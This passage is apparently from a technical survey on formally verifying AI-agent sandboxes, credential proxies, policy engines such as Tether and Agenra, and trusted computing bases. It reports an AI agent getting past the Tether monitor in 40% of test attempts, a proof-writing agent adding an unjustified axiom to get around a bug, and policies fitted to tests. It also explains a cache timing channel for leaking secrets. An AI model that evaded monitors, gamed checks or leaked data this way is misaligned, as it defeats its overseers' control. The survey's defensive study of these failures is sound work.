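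This version was functionally correct and crash safe, meaning that an interrupted operation either took full effect or had no effect. It did not meet the new definition because its specification has no operation that counts right guesses and ignores wrong ones. The team fixed it by saving at the same moment whether the guess was right or wrong.

Of the other two devices, one hashes passwords with a stored secret and the other generates one-time login codes. Verifying the login-code device revealed that the running time of an instruction for computing remainders varied, which leaked information beyond the six-digit code. But Knox could not handle the arithmetic of public-key signatures, so it could not have verified the payment signer.

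### Parfait

Parfait, a successor from 2024, can verify signing devices. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues divided the proof between five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, C code, assembly code and the circuit. They proved that information-preserving refinement is transitive, so if each level refines the one above it, the circuit refines the specification. It is transitive because emulators can be chained. One turns signals on wires into byte messages, and the next turns those messages into calls to the specification.

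Only the last step, from assembly to circuit, involves time. Parfait runs this program's assembly code and the circuit side by side, and a solver repeatedly confirms that they agree. The signing device takes tens of millions of cycles per signature, so the check needed hundreds of millions of solver queries. It does not prove that the processor runs other programs correctly.

| Device | Specification (lines) | Software (lines) | Hardware (lines) | Checking time |
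|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox: PIN backup | 32 | 190 | 2,670 | 3.6 hours |
| Knox: password hasher | 5 | 240 | 3,020 | 1.3 hours |
| Knox: one-time codes | 10 | 360 | 2,950 | 52 minutes |
| Parfait: password hasher | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Parfait: signer | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |

The specification sizes exclude the definitions of standard cryptographic algorithms. The Parfait figures are for devices built on Ibex, an open-source processor. Once the framework existed, the password hasher took two hours to write and verify, and moving the devices to another processor took two more hours and ten new lines of proof. The signer produces 1.1 signatures per second, which is fast enough for signing software releases. Two commercial devices produce 12.5 and 13.7 per second, and the signer is slower mainly because the verified compiler produces slower code.

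The specification's 40 lines need careful reading. Each ECDSA signature uses a number that must never repeat, because anyone with two signatures made with the same number can calculate the key. The specification derives this number from a counter and a second secret. If it had reused the number instead, the proof could still have succeeded, and correct signatures would have leaked the key.

The specification also sets no practical limit on what the device signs or how often. An attacker who took over the connected computer could not copy the key but could request signatures for as long as the attack lasted. A payment device's specification should therefore include the payee list and counter, rather than leaving them to software on the computer. For the coding agent, the device could similarly require the user to approve each release by pressing a button on it.

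Parfait's proofs apply to simple processors and exclude physical attacks, such as measuring the device's power use. Its definition requires a deterministic specification, though Zhao (2024) presents a version for devices with true random number generators. Each new program also needs its own check against the circuit. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) avoid this by proving once that a processor's timing depends only on permitted information, such as memory addresses and branch conditions. An automatic analysis then checks that a program keeps its secrets out of that information. So far they have done this for an encryption program and a processor with a minimal instruction set.

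### Credential proxies

Most services that agents use expect an API key or access token in each request and don't accept signatures from a hardware device, so the useful operation is to send a request with the credential attached. By 2026, several products did this with a proxy outside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic also recommends this arrangement in its deployment guide for Claude Code.

According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, the open-source sandbox Nono gives a tool running inside it a phantom credential, a stand-in that does not work elsewhere. A proxy fetches the real credential from a store such as the operating system's keychain and adds it only to requests to the approved service. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy for Docker's sandboxes. Some services require a signature over each request, and a proxy can do the signing. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential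 injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes one that replaces the placeholder credentials and recalculates the signature.

An attacker who takes over an agent can still use the proxy, so the design in *Caging the Agents* (2026), for AI agents in healthcare, also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) states security goals for a similar broker, including that the agent never learns the secret, and describes a prototype and a plan for testing it. None of these proxies comes with a machine-checked proof.

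### What a proof about a proxy would have to cover

The easiest part of a proof would be a trace property much like Quark's theorem about sockets. For every trace tr,

if "credential c sent to host h" is in tr, then h ∈ approved(c).

The proof would have to cover the check that the server really is h, as well as redirects, in which a server tells the client to repeat its request elsewhere. Docker's proxy adds credentials only to encrypted HTTPS requests, because anyone on the network could read credentials sent unencrypted.

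Secrecy is harder to prove because the service receives the credential. For example, a service might include the request's headers in an error message, and the proxy would then pass the credential back to the agent. For user-defined secrets, Docker's proxy searches responses for the secret and masks it, including in several common encodings. Docker warns that this can't guarantee secrecy, since a service could split the secret across separate fields, and the filter does not inspect WebSocket messages. Filtering is also difficult when responses arrive as a continuous stream. Nono's proxy forwards such streams without buffering them, according to its source code.

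A realistic theorem would treat the service's responses as outside inputs. Take two runs with the same agent but different credentials:

if responses(run 1) = responses(run 2), then view(run 1) = view(run 2),

where "view" is everything the agent observes. This would show that the proxy itself adds no leak, but someone would still have to trust the service not to return the credential. A proxy could reduce that trust by extracting a few expected fields from each response and discarding the rest. With a signing key the problem does not arise, because the service never receives the key. Docker's sandboxes use this approach for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Programs in the sandbox can ask a helper on the host for signatures but can't read the private key.

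A service may also issue new credentials. If the proxy approves every request to a host, the agent might ask that host for a new access token and receive it in the response. The original credential would remain secret, and both theorems would still hold. The policy therefore has to restrict the kinds of request as well as the hosts.

### Revoking the use of a key

If the agent never has a copy of the key, the user can withdraw access by telling the kernel or proxy to stop using it. The property to prove is that, in every trace, the key is never sent after the proxy has confirmed its revocation.

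Supporting revocation in the payment kernel takes one extra bit of state, which the revoke operation sets and the pay operation checks. The kernel handles one request at a time, so no other request can run between the check and the signature. A proxy normally handles many requests at once, so it might check that a request is allowed, then confirm a revocation, and only then send the request.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a monitor that gives coding agents temporary handles and cancels them when a subtask ends. In one test, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse a cancelled handle, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten. The tested version handles requests one at a time. Santos-Grueiro notes that a concurrent version would need to enforce an equivalent order or check again immediately before each action. Otherwise, an action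 approved before revocation could still run afterwards.

A proof could use locks, as the xv6 proof does, to show that a program cannot use a credential after it is revoked. A request would have to hold a lock while sending the credential, and revocation would take that lock and never release it. The proxy would also have to close any open connections that the credential had authorised, because the service might keep accepting commands on them.

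The proof must also cover stored copies of credentials. Docker's proxy can fetch a credential from a password manager, but by default it then keeps the value for 55 minutes. If the user changes only the entry in the password manager, the proxy may keep sending the old value for that long. Users can avoid this by making the proxy fetch the value every time. Deleting a credential may not end the agent's access either. If a user deletes the credential assigned to one sandbox, the proxy goes back to the general credential for that service, if there is one. A theorem about only the deleted credential would hold even though the agent still had access. The proof should show that the agent can no longer use the service with any of the user's credentials.

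Revocation can't cancel signatures that the kernel has already released. An agent could obtain its three signed payments and submit them a month after losing access. To prevent this, the kernel could include an expiry time in each signed message, but the bank would have to check it.

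## Verifying the rules that govern an AI agent

The payment kernel's rules are part of its code, so one proof covers both. A coding agent's rules change more often, because one task may need a new package server and the next a second project. Developers therefore tend to keep the policy in a separate file, and a program called a policy engine applies it to each request. Relying on such a system means accepting three claims:

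- The policy has the property its author wants, for example that private files never leave the machine.
- The engine applies the policy correctly.
- The engine receives an accurate account of what the agent does.

These three claims are easy to confuse. *ClawLess*, for instance, describes its policies as formally verified, but that covers only the first claim. Any one of them can be false while the other two are true. A correct engine will enforce a carelessly written policy, and a good policy doesn't help if the engine's input shows only that a command read a file when the command also sent the file somewhere.

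### Searching a policy for a forbidden request

Even a short policy can be hard to check by reading because its rules interact. *Policy Prover*, a guide to NVIDIA's agent sandbox OpenShell, gives the example of a read-only directory that a writable one overrides. OpenShell includes a prover that uses the solver Z3 to look for such problems before the agent runs. According to *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026), the code change that added the Rust version in April, the prover checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write where the developer meant it only to read.

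Suppose the coding agent may download packages but must not publish any, and the policy has two rules:

1. Any program may send GET requests, which only read, to packages.example.
2. The installer may open any connection to packages.example on port 443.

Let r be a request, with a program, a host, a port and a method. The policy becomes the formula

allow(r) = (host = packages.example ∧ method = GET) ∨ (program = installer ∧ host = packages.example ∧ port = 443).

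Publishing uses the method PUT, so the solver searches for a request r that satisfies

allow(r) ∧ method = PUT.

It finds one in which the installer sends a PUT request to packages.example on port 443. The second rule allows this because it doesn't mention the method. If the developer limits that rule to GET as well, the formula has no solution. The result then holds for every program and every port, including those nobody would have thought to test.

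OpenShell's prover looks for rules like the second one. According to NVIDIA, each sandbox has a supervisor, separate from the agent's programs, that checks outgoing requests. Where the developer has configured the supervisor to inspect requests, it can allow reads and block writes through the same service. Elsewhere it can check only where a connection goes, so a rule that looks read-only may still allow writes.

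A solver can also compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request r that satisfies

new(r) ∧ ¬old(r).

A solver can check whether a new version of a policy grants anything that the old one refused. This is useful when an AI agent writes the policy. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests, and that the policy may then fail on other inputs. Google addresses this with a framework that uses Z3 to prove properties of rules written in its Common Expression Language.

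Amazon's policy language, Cedar, also supports this sort of analysis. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains its use in a service for running agents. A tool translates Cedar policies into formulas for a solver, and Sistla and colleagues describe this analysis as verified in Lean, a proof assistant. Without such a proof, a mistake in the translation could make even a correct solver analyze a different policy from the one written.

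Both analyses cover one request at a time. They can show that no single request uploads a file from the private directory, but they can't detect a problem that arises only from a sequence of individually acceptable requests.

### Policies that block legitimate work

A policy that refuses every request will pass any test that checks only whether forbidden requests are refused. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) show how easily a policy can block too much. They used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules for tool calls. The instruction to authenticate users before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that did the authenticating, so no conversation could get past that step.

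Simple checks against the list of tools, without a solver, repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. With the remaining rules in force, the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The checks need almost no mathematics, so it makes sense to run them before attempting a proof.

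Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, compares the agent with a reference agent instead of using a written policy. The reference follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent has "relative integrity" if the reference, given the same trusted inputs, could also do everything an attacker can make the agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If text in the email makes the agent send a second payment, the agent fails, because the reference pays only once. If the text changes the payee to Mallory, the agent passes, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her. Anyone using the theory for payments would therefore still want a list of approved payees. Dongol proved the theory in Isabelle.

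### Permissions that run out

In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the policy engine keeps track of permissions that an agent uses up, such as permission to send one email. The core of the engine is a compiled Lean program, and the proofs are about the same functions that run. Cedar instead has a Lean model and a separate, faster engine written in Rust. Its developers send the same requests to both and compare the answers, which is good evidence that the Rust code is correct but not a proof.

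In Agenra's main example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The text must come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the public fields, and the address must come from a particular directory lookup. Before each call, the core checks these rules and uses up the permission. The surrounding Python code runs the mail tool only after that. If the email fails to send, the agent does not get the permission back, for much the same reason that the payment kernel saves its counter before it signs.

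Shivakumar and colleagues proved that every call the core admits has permission from both the user and the application, and that no permission exceeds its limit. They also proved that the address always comes from the chosen lookup. If two lookups give different addresses, the agent can't use either for the rest of the task.

These theorems did not prevent a mistake in the policy. The first version had no rule about where the text came from, so the agent could send Alice any public text. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from trials with real models, that version allowed five that it should have refused. The engine had applied the policy correctly. The new rule refuses all five, but another rule is needed to check which document went into Sanitize.

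Changing a policy is also riskier when permissions run out. Suppose an agent has to delete files A and B once each, and for each request the engine uses the first permission that fits and has not run out:

| | First permission | Second permission |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Delete B, once | Delete A, once |
| New policy | Delete A or B, once | Delete A, once |

The new policy allows every individual request that the old one allowed, but not every sequence of requests. Under the old policy, the agent can delete A with the second permission and then B with the first. Under the new one, deleting A uses up the first permission, so the agent can't then delete B. It can instead delete A twice, which the old policy never allowed. The change therefore blocks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one. Analyzing requests one at a time would show only that the policy had become more permissive.

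Choosing permissions more cleverly does not fully solve this, because an engine that cannot predict later requests will sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the first request is for A. If the engine uses up the first permission, a later request for B fails, and if it uses up the second, a later request for C fails.

Agenra therefore checks the change itself. It looks for a relation between the permissions left under the old policy and those left under the new one. The relation must hold at the start, and whenever the old policy can grant a request, the new one must be able to grant it too, leaving the two still related. By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before still works:

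allowed(old) ⊆ allowed(new).

The team tested the check on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check took about a tenth of a second. However, a change that preserves every workflow may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit in the report task from one email to two passes the check but lets the agent send the report twice.

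The proofs assume that developers have correctly declared what each tool does. In one experiment, the declaration for a batch file-deletion tool listed fewer deletions than the tool carried out, and the engine allowed an undeclared deletion.

### Labels and the three commands

Nobody can declare in advance what a shell command does, since it may run any program. Tether, a monitor for coding agents, works out the effects of each command and keeps a label on every file. For confidentiality, the labels are

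Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret.

Recall the example from the first section, in which an agent uploads a status report, copies a sensitive inventory into it and tries to upload it again. Sistla and colleagues label the inventory, servers.csv, Sensitive and the report, report.txt, Public. The condition for uploading a file to an outside site is

label(file) ≤ Public.

The table follows the labels through the three commands.

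| Step | Abstract action | Decision | servers.csv afterwards | report.txt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Sensitive | Public |
| 1 | upload(report.txt, site) | Allowed | Sensitive | Public |
| 2 | copy(servers.csv, report.txt) | Allowed | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 3 | upload(report.txt, site) | Refused | Sensitive | Sensitive |

At step 1 the report is Public, so the upload satisfies the rule. Tether allows step 2 because no rule restricts copying within the machine, but the report takes on the Sensitive label of the file copied over it. At step 3 the rule requires Sensitive ≤ Public, which is false, so Tether blocks the upload. Only the label has changed since step 1; the command and the policy are the same. If the agent then copied a public file over the report, the label would return to Public and Tether would allow the upload again.

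The label follows the contents through any number of copies, so one rule is enough. Dogwood, an AWS language that extends Cedar, takes another approach. InfoQ (2026) describes it as a way to express what a sequence of tool calls may add up to. It keeps a log of events but no labels, so a rule has to describe the chain of copies that leads to an upload. If there are m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes

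m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, which is already 120 for three kinds of action and four copies. A developer could instead forbid uploading anything written after the agent first opened the inventory, but that would also block harmless reports. This comparison comes from Tether's developers, though the count follows from the way Dogwood's rules work.

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning the text that the language model has in front of it. When a command prints a file, the context label rises to at least the label of that file:

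context′ = max(context, label(file)).

Anything the agent later writes from its context gets at least that label. This is necessary because a model that has read the inventory could restate it in its own words, and no system call would link the new text to the inventory. In the example, the copy command did not print the inventory, so the context stayed Public. If the agent had displayed the inventory first, Tether's fuller rule, which also considers the context label, would have refused even the first upload. None of Tether's actions lowers the context label, so one careless read can limit an agent for the rest of its task.

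### Proofs about Tether's policy

Tether's policies are Lean definitions, and the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs refer to. Some theorems apply to every policy. For example, adding a rule that allows an action can never override a rule that refuses it, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the policy they used in their experiments, which has 24 rules. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided the context starts at Sensitive or below. Only two abstract actions can raise the context label: reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy refuses both if the data is Secret. So if the context is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, then afterwards

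context′ = max(context, label(data)) ≤ Sensitive.

By induction, this holds after any number of actions. Unlike the solver's result for single requests, it covers whole traces.

A language model wrote these proofs, and Lean checked them. If a property is false, the model can search for a sequence of actions that violates it, and Lean can confirm the violation. Tether analyzes one run at a time, so it cannot guarantee noninterference.

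### From system calls to abstract actions

The proofs start from abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", but a shell command produces system calls, which the action mapping translates into those actions. If the mapping misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label and Tether allows the third command, even though every theorem about the policy is still true.

Tether first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so changes stay separate from the real files. It records the system calls, while a local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether then works out the abstract actions and applies the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether commits the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

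There are 11 abstract actions. For a write to a file, the mapping depends on what the process has already read:

- If it has read no files, the action is a write.
- If it has read one file, the action is a copy from that file.
- If it has read several, the action combines all of them.

Sending data over the network works similarly. If the process has read a file, Tether treats the request as an upload of that file, even if the request contained something else. It has to overestimate because system calls do not reveal what a program does with data in its own memory. These errors cause false alarms but do not let data escape.

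Nobody has proved that the mapping is complete. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating random sequences of file operations whose correct labels they knew in advance. They carried out each sequence with randomly chosen shell commands and system calls, and checked that Tether reached the same labels and decisions. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor in ten small tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version, which already had the verified policy engine, so verifying the engine was not enough to stop it. The team then fixed the gaps the agent had exposed, such as a kind of file link that the tracer had missed, and the agent never succeeded against the third version. Each gap had a definite cause and could be fixed permanently, which is an advantage over adjusting a language model's instructions.

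### What Tether blocked

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes alongside a harmful task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs that were in scope. The table also gives results for Auto Mode, the monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses a language model to judge commands. The team tested Auto Mode with its normal rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

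| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | False alarms on benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

A run counted only if every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can model. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries, and runs that depended on services the team could not imitate. It also excluded harm that breaks no rule about files or networks, such as a malicious change to a source file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would need a language model to judge their content. A stricter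 policy that forbids background processes and databases could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% respectively, but it would also stop any honest task that needs them.

The team refined the policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks until it blocked the attacks without refusing too much benign work. They did not use the harmful side tasks when setting labels for particular tasks, but the shared rules may still fit these benchmarks better than they would fit a new company's work. The runs were also recorded beforehand, so the agents could not respond to a refusal.

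Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, often during a package installation, and 7 came from contacting undeclared hosts. A developer might well want to know about these 57 actions. The other 17 came from commands that opened sensitive files without needing their contents, such as a search through the whole disk.

A false-alarm rate of about 5% may be tolerable in a benchmark but tiresome in practice. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, then at Tether's overall rate of 4.7% the monitor would raise about 47 false alarms for each real alarm. Users who approve nearly every prompt out of habit might well approve the harmful run too.

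### Enforcement at each system call

*ClawLess* checks each system call as the agent makes it, without running the command in a disposable layer first. Its policy gives permissions to three groups: downloaded scripts in an inner sandbox, the agent, and the monitor. For every file or other resource e, a script may have no more permissions than the agent, and the agent no more than the monitor:

P(e, script) ⊆ P(e, agent) ⊆ P(e, monitor).

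The permissions are Read, Write, Append, Visible and NoExecute. NoExecute is the only one that takes an ability away. Running unknown code is more dangerous the more trusted a program is, so stating this permission negatively keeps the order the same for all five. Visible lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it, much like the credential proxies in the last section. A solver checks a proposed configuration against rules like these, and would report a problem if a developer let the agent run downloaded scripts outside the inner sandbox.

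ClawLess uses a table of the permissions each system call needs as its action mapping. For example, sendfile copies data straight from a file to a network connection, so it needs Read for the file and Write for the connection. The monitor attaches a small program to the point where system calls enter the kernel. When the agent reads from a file descriptor, this program looks up the matching path and checks the policy, so it also depends on an accurate record of which descriptor refers to which file.

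The policy can also depend on earlier actions. One rule in the paper forbids the agent from writing to outside connections once it has read a sensitive file. This would stop the third command in Tether's example, because the copy command reads the inventory. It would also stop the agent from uploading an unrelated public file afterwards, which Tether allows. However, ClawLess does not have to track where data goes, which leaves less room for error.

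The paper assumes that the monitor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though it acknowledges that no software is free of them. It reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how often the table misses something or how much legitimate work the rules prevent.

### What each system leaves to trust

| System | Policy | Engine | Account of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Solver checks single requests | Not covered by the prover | Supervisor's view of files and traffic |
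| Cedar | Solver checks single requests | Rust code tested against a Lean model | Whatever the calling program reports |
| Agenra | Proofs about changes; limited search of workflows | Lean core proved; Python around it trusted | Developers' declarations for each tool |
| Tether | Seven properties proved for all traces | Written and proved in Lean | Inferred from system calls, tested but not proved |
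| ClawLess | Solver checks configurations | Assumed to have no flaws | Table of system calls, with no reported tests |

No system in the table has a proof for the third claim, and this is probably where a capable agent would get past the rules. Agenra's approach is reasonable for an assistant with a dozen tools that one team maintains, since someone can read a dozen declarations carefully, but it is no use for an agent with a shell. Tether can handle a shell, but its users have to trust the tracer, the proxy, the disposable file system, the action mapping and Linux.

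The third claim is much easier to prove if the developer's agent runs, as suggested earlier, in a virtual machine with one channel to a small mediating kernel. Each request to that kernel already specifies its effect, so there is hardly any mapping from requests to effects to get wrong, and a proof of the kernel can include it.

The disadvantage is that the kernel can't follow data inside the virtual machine. It would have to give the whole machine one label, as Tether does for the agent's context. The label would rise whenever the agent opened a more sensitive file, and it would never fall. The proof that Secret data stays out of Tether's context would apply almost unchanged. But once the agent had opened a confidential file, the kernel would have to refuse any request that could carry data to a less trusted place, even a harmless one. The developer would need to start a fresh virtual machine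 for the next public task.

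## Listing what must still be trusted

Even when the coding agent runs in a virtual machine and a small verified kernel handles its requests, as recommended, the kernel's theorem applies only if the listed assumptions hold. A user of the kernel can work out what those assumptions cover by starting from the theorem.

The first step is to list what the theorem mentions. If the theorem is that every file in the trace belongs to the project, someone had to define "file" and "belongs", and a wrong definition changes what the theorem means. This step can reveal parts that nobody thought of as trusted. One of Quark's theorems is that the kernel's state changes only when the user presses a control key. In the formal version, the state changes only when the kernel has read a certain character from its standard input. A 60-line Python program puts those characters there, so the informal version depends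 on that program too, although Jang and colleagues leave all their Python code off their list of trusted parts.

The second step is to list what the proof assumes. Proof assistants can do much of this automatically. Rocq has a command that prints every axiom behind a theorem, and for xv6 it prints a standard axiom about functions and two that the processor model needs. The command is especially useful when AI agents write the proofs. In the xv6 project, an agent got stuck on a function with an unnoticed bug and added an axiom to get past it. For seL4, a person lists the kernel's entry points once, and the prover then requires a proof or an explicit assumption for every C function those entry points call, as the forum discussion *Which code is verified?* explains.

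The last step is to list what the theorem leaves out, such as timing or whether the kernel keeps responding. No tool can produce this list. The best method is probably to go through a fixed set of headings, such as those in the table below, and ask what the theorem establishes about each.

### Why the verified code drops off the list

Jang and colleagues leave the 859 lines of Quark's kernel out of the trusted computing base, even though a fault in them could give one site's cookies to another. If the code could send a cookie to the wrong tab, its proof would contain a false step and the checker would reject the proof. Anyone who trusts the checker, the definitions and whatever runs the code therefore does not need to trust the code separately.

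A proof removes the need to trust a kernel's code only for the properties in its theorem. The proof for xv6 covers protecting the kernel's own memory from user programs but not noninterference, so anyone who relies on xv6 to keep one program's secrets from another still has to trust all 6,657 lines of the kernel.

### The inventories of Quark, seL4 and xv6

The table combines the lists in Jang and colleagues' paper, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. It also includes what the theorems leave out.

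| | Quark | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Coq's type checker | Isabelle; for the binary, also HOL4, Z3 and SONOLAR | Rocq's checker and its command for listing axioms |
| Statement proved | 142 lines of security properties, and the definitions they use | Security properties and the definitions they use | 4,627 lines of project definitions and 21,212 of the RISC-V model, besides libraries |
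| Compiler and runtime | OCaml compiler and runtime | None where the binary proof applies; otherwise the C compiler and linker | None, but two translators that bring the kernel's bytes and the processor model into Rocq |
| Other software | Operating system, chroot sandbox, 538 lines of basic operations | About 340 lines of assembly on Arm | None inside the kernel |
| Processor | Left to the operating system | Works as the model predicts, including its caches | Matches the RISC-V and shared-memory models |
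| Devices that access memory directly | Left to the operating system | Absent or well behaved | Disk controller matches its model |
| Start-up | Operating system | About 1,200 lines of boot code | Whatever loads the kernel into memory |
| Configuration and policy | Tab suffixes, list of extra domains | Which program gets which capability | Which files a sandboxed program inherits |
| Left out | Timing, liveness | Timing channels | Leaks between programs, liveness |

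The people who fill in the configuration row are part of the base too, since the theorems hold even if they make a mistake.

The xv6 figures come from another Rocq command, which finds every definition that a theorem's statement uses. Of the 4,627 lines, 1,591 describe what may appear on the console, 1,797 describe devices, 1,202 describe the rest of the machine and its shared memory, and 37 describe the initial disk. The RISC-V processor model brings the total to about 25,800 lines, which is under 2% of the project's 1.6 million lines of Rocq but nearly four times the length of the kernel. A reviewer does not have to check the processor model entirely from scratch, since RISC-V International has adopted it and other projects use it.

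One easily missed assumption in seL4 concerns address translation, which is switched on while the kernel runs and could change what the kernel's own memory accesses do. The project proved a set of conditions under which memory behaves normally, but no machine check confirms that the set is complete. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which appears in Proofcraft's *News* (2026), rests on the same published assumptions.

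### Replacing trusted parts

An item usually comes off the list because something smaller or better tested replaces it. An early article on the seL4 project, *seL4*, assumed a correct compiler. The later proof about the binary removed that assumption but relies on a mathematical model of the processor's instructions and on several additional automatic tools.

Another solution is a verified compiler, which has a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code does. Users then trust definitions of the two languages instead of the compiler's code. Jang and colleagues cite random tests in which the verified C compiler CompCert was substantially more reliable than GCC and LLVM. They suggest compiling Quark's kernel with a related compiler, running it on seL4, and confining the tabs with a verified sandbox called RockSalt, which together would remove the largest items from Quark's list.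 They had not done this, because all three were research prototypes and combining them would have been very difficult.

Handwritten assembly and boot code don't have to be trusted if the proof is about machine instructions, as it is for xv6. The xv6 theorem assumes that the kernel's bytes are already in memory when the processor executes its first instruction. On a real machine, another program has to load those bytes, and it must be trusted to load the right ones.

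Devices that access memory directly, such as disks and network cards, can bypass the processor's memory protection. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, can keep them out of the kernel's memory, but then the IOMMU and the code that configures it must also be trusted. Developers can instead verify the driver, or put a small verified program between the driver and the device to check every command.

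The proof checker is already small, and people can rely on it less by checking the proof again with a separate program. Isabelle supports a small program for this. *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about the proof to worry first about the hardware and other assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems.

Joining two proofs can add an item to the list of what must be trusted. If the developer's mediating kernel runs on seL4, its proof has to assume what each seL4 system call does. The seL4 manual is the natural source for these assumptions, but Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has proved that the formal specification matches the manual's descriptions. This is hardest to prove for calls that wait. A program that asks to receive a signal may wait while other programs enter seL4 any number of times, and the proof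 must show that none of those entries changes anything the waiting program relies on. By July 2026, such proofs were almost complete for a few cases. Until someone finishes the ones that the mediating kernel needs, its users have to trust that seL4's proof supports what the mediating kernel's proof assumes.

### Testing the hardware model

A proof about machine code is only as good as its model of the machine, and nobody can prove that a model matches a physical chip. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested theirs against three references: the emulator QEMU, a commercial RISC-V board, and a simulation of CVA6, an open-source processor design. Each test is a short program that leaves its results in a 4-kilobyte page of memory. Some tests have several correct results, because two cores may race to change the same address. The requirement is therefore

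observed results ⊆ results the model allows.

For each page they observed, they had to prove that some sequence of steps in the model produces it. The theorem covers everything the model allows but nothing else, so the model may allow more than the hardware does, but any result that only the hardware can produce is dangerous.

The 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. In one serious case, the model's disk completed requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU's disk sometimes did not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the model to allow any order and then had to repair the driver's proof. The first model of shared memory made every core's writes visible to all the others at once, but in the tests a core sometimes read an old value after another core had written a new one.

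The disk tests ran only on QEMU, because the other two references lack that kind of disk, so no test has checked the model of direct memory access against a physical device. The model of the buffer that stores recent address translations is too specific. It assumes exactly 64 entries in fixed positions, and one test on QEMU produced a result that it does not allow. RISC-V lets chips reorder writes more freely than the shared-memory model does, and the theorem does not cover chips that do so.

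### Why the list never becomes empty

Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a back door can exist without appearing in any source code. He described a C compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would find this alteration, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He could then restore the original source, and anyone who recompiled it with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

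A proof about the binary protects xv6 from a compiler like this, because the back door would change the kernel's bytes and the proof would fail for the new bytes. But Rocq is also a compiled program. A malicious compiler could recognise Rocq's source and make Rocq accept a false theorem about one particular kernel. A malicious Python interpreter could alter the script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq, so that Rocq checked a clean copy while the machine ran the kernel with the back door. Someone could verify Rocq, but they would need a checker for that proof, a compiler to build the checker and a processor to run it.

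Independent checks make such an attack much harder. After finishing the Rocq proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an AI agent translate the whole development into Lean. The Lean version is about half as long and takes about a fifth of the time to check. An attacker would have to corrupt both proof assistants in compatible ways. But both versions use the same description of the processor, so a mistake there could affect both. Neither can show that a physical chip matches its design.

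### Lampson's confinement problem

The theorems about Quark, seL4 and xv6 all leave out timing. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a service from leaking its client's secrets. A program that may not send a message openly can still pass information through a covert channel, something not meant for communication. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes storage channels from timing channels. A program receives information through a storage channel by reading a value, such as the shared file position in xv6, and through a timing channel by measuring how long something takes.

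The seL4 confidentiality proof covers only storage channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification does not model time.

Processor caches, which hold data as well as instructions, create timing channels even between programs that share no memory. Suppose a hostile program that knows a secret takes turns with the agent on one core, and the core's cache has 64 sections:

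1. The agent reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. The other program runs and reads an address that belongs to one of the 64 sections, which pushes out the agent's data there.
3. The agent reads its memory again and times each access. One section is slow.

Identifying which of the 64 sections is slow gives the agent log₂ 64 = 6 bits per turn. At 100 turns a second with no noise, that would be 600 bits a second, so the agent could receive a 256-bit key in under half a second without either program breaking an access rule.

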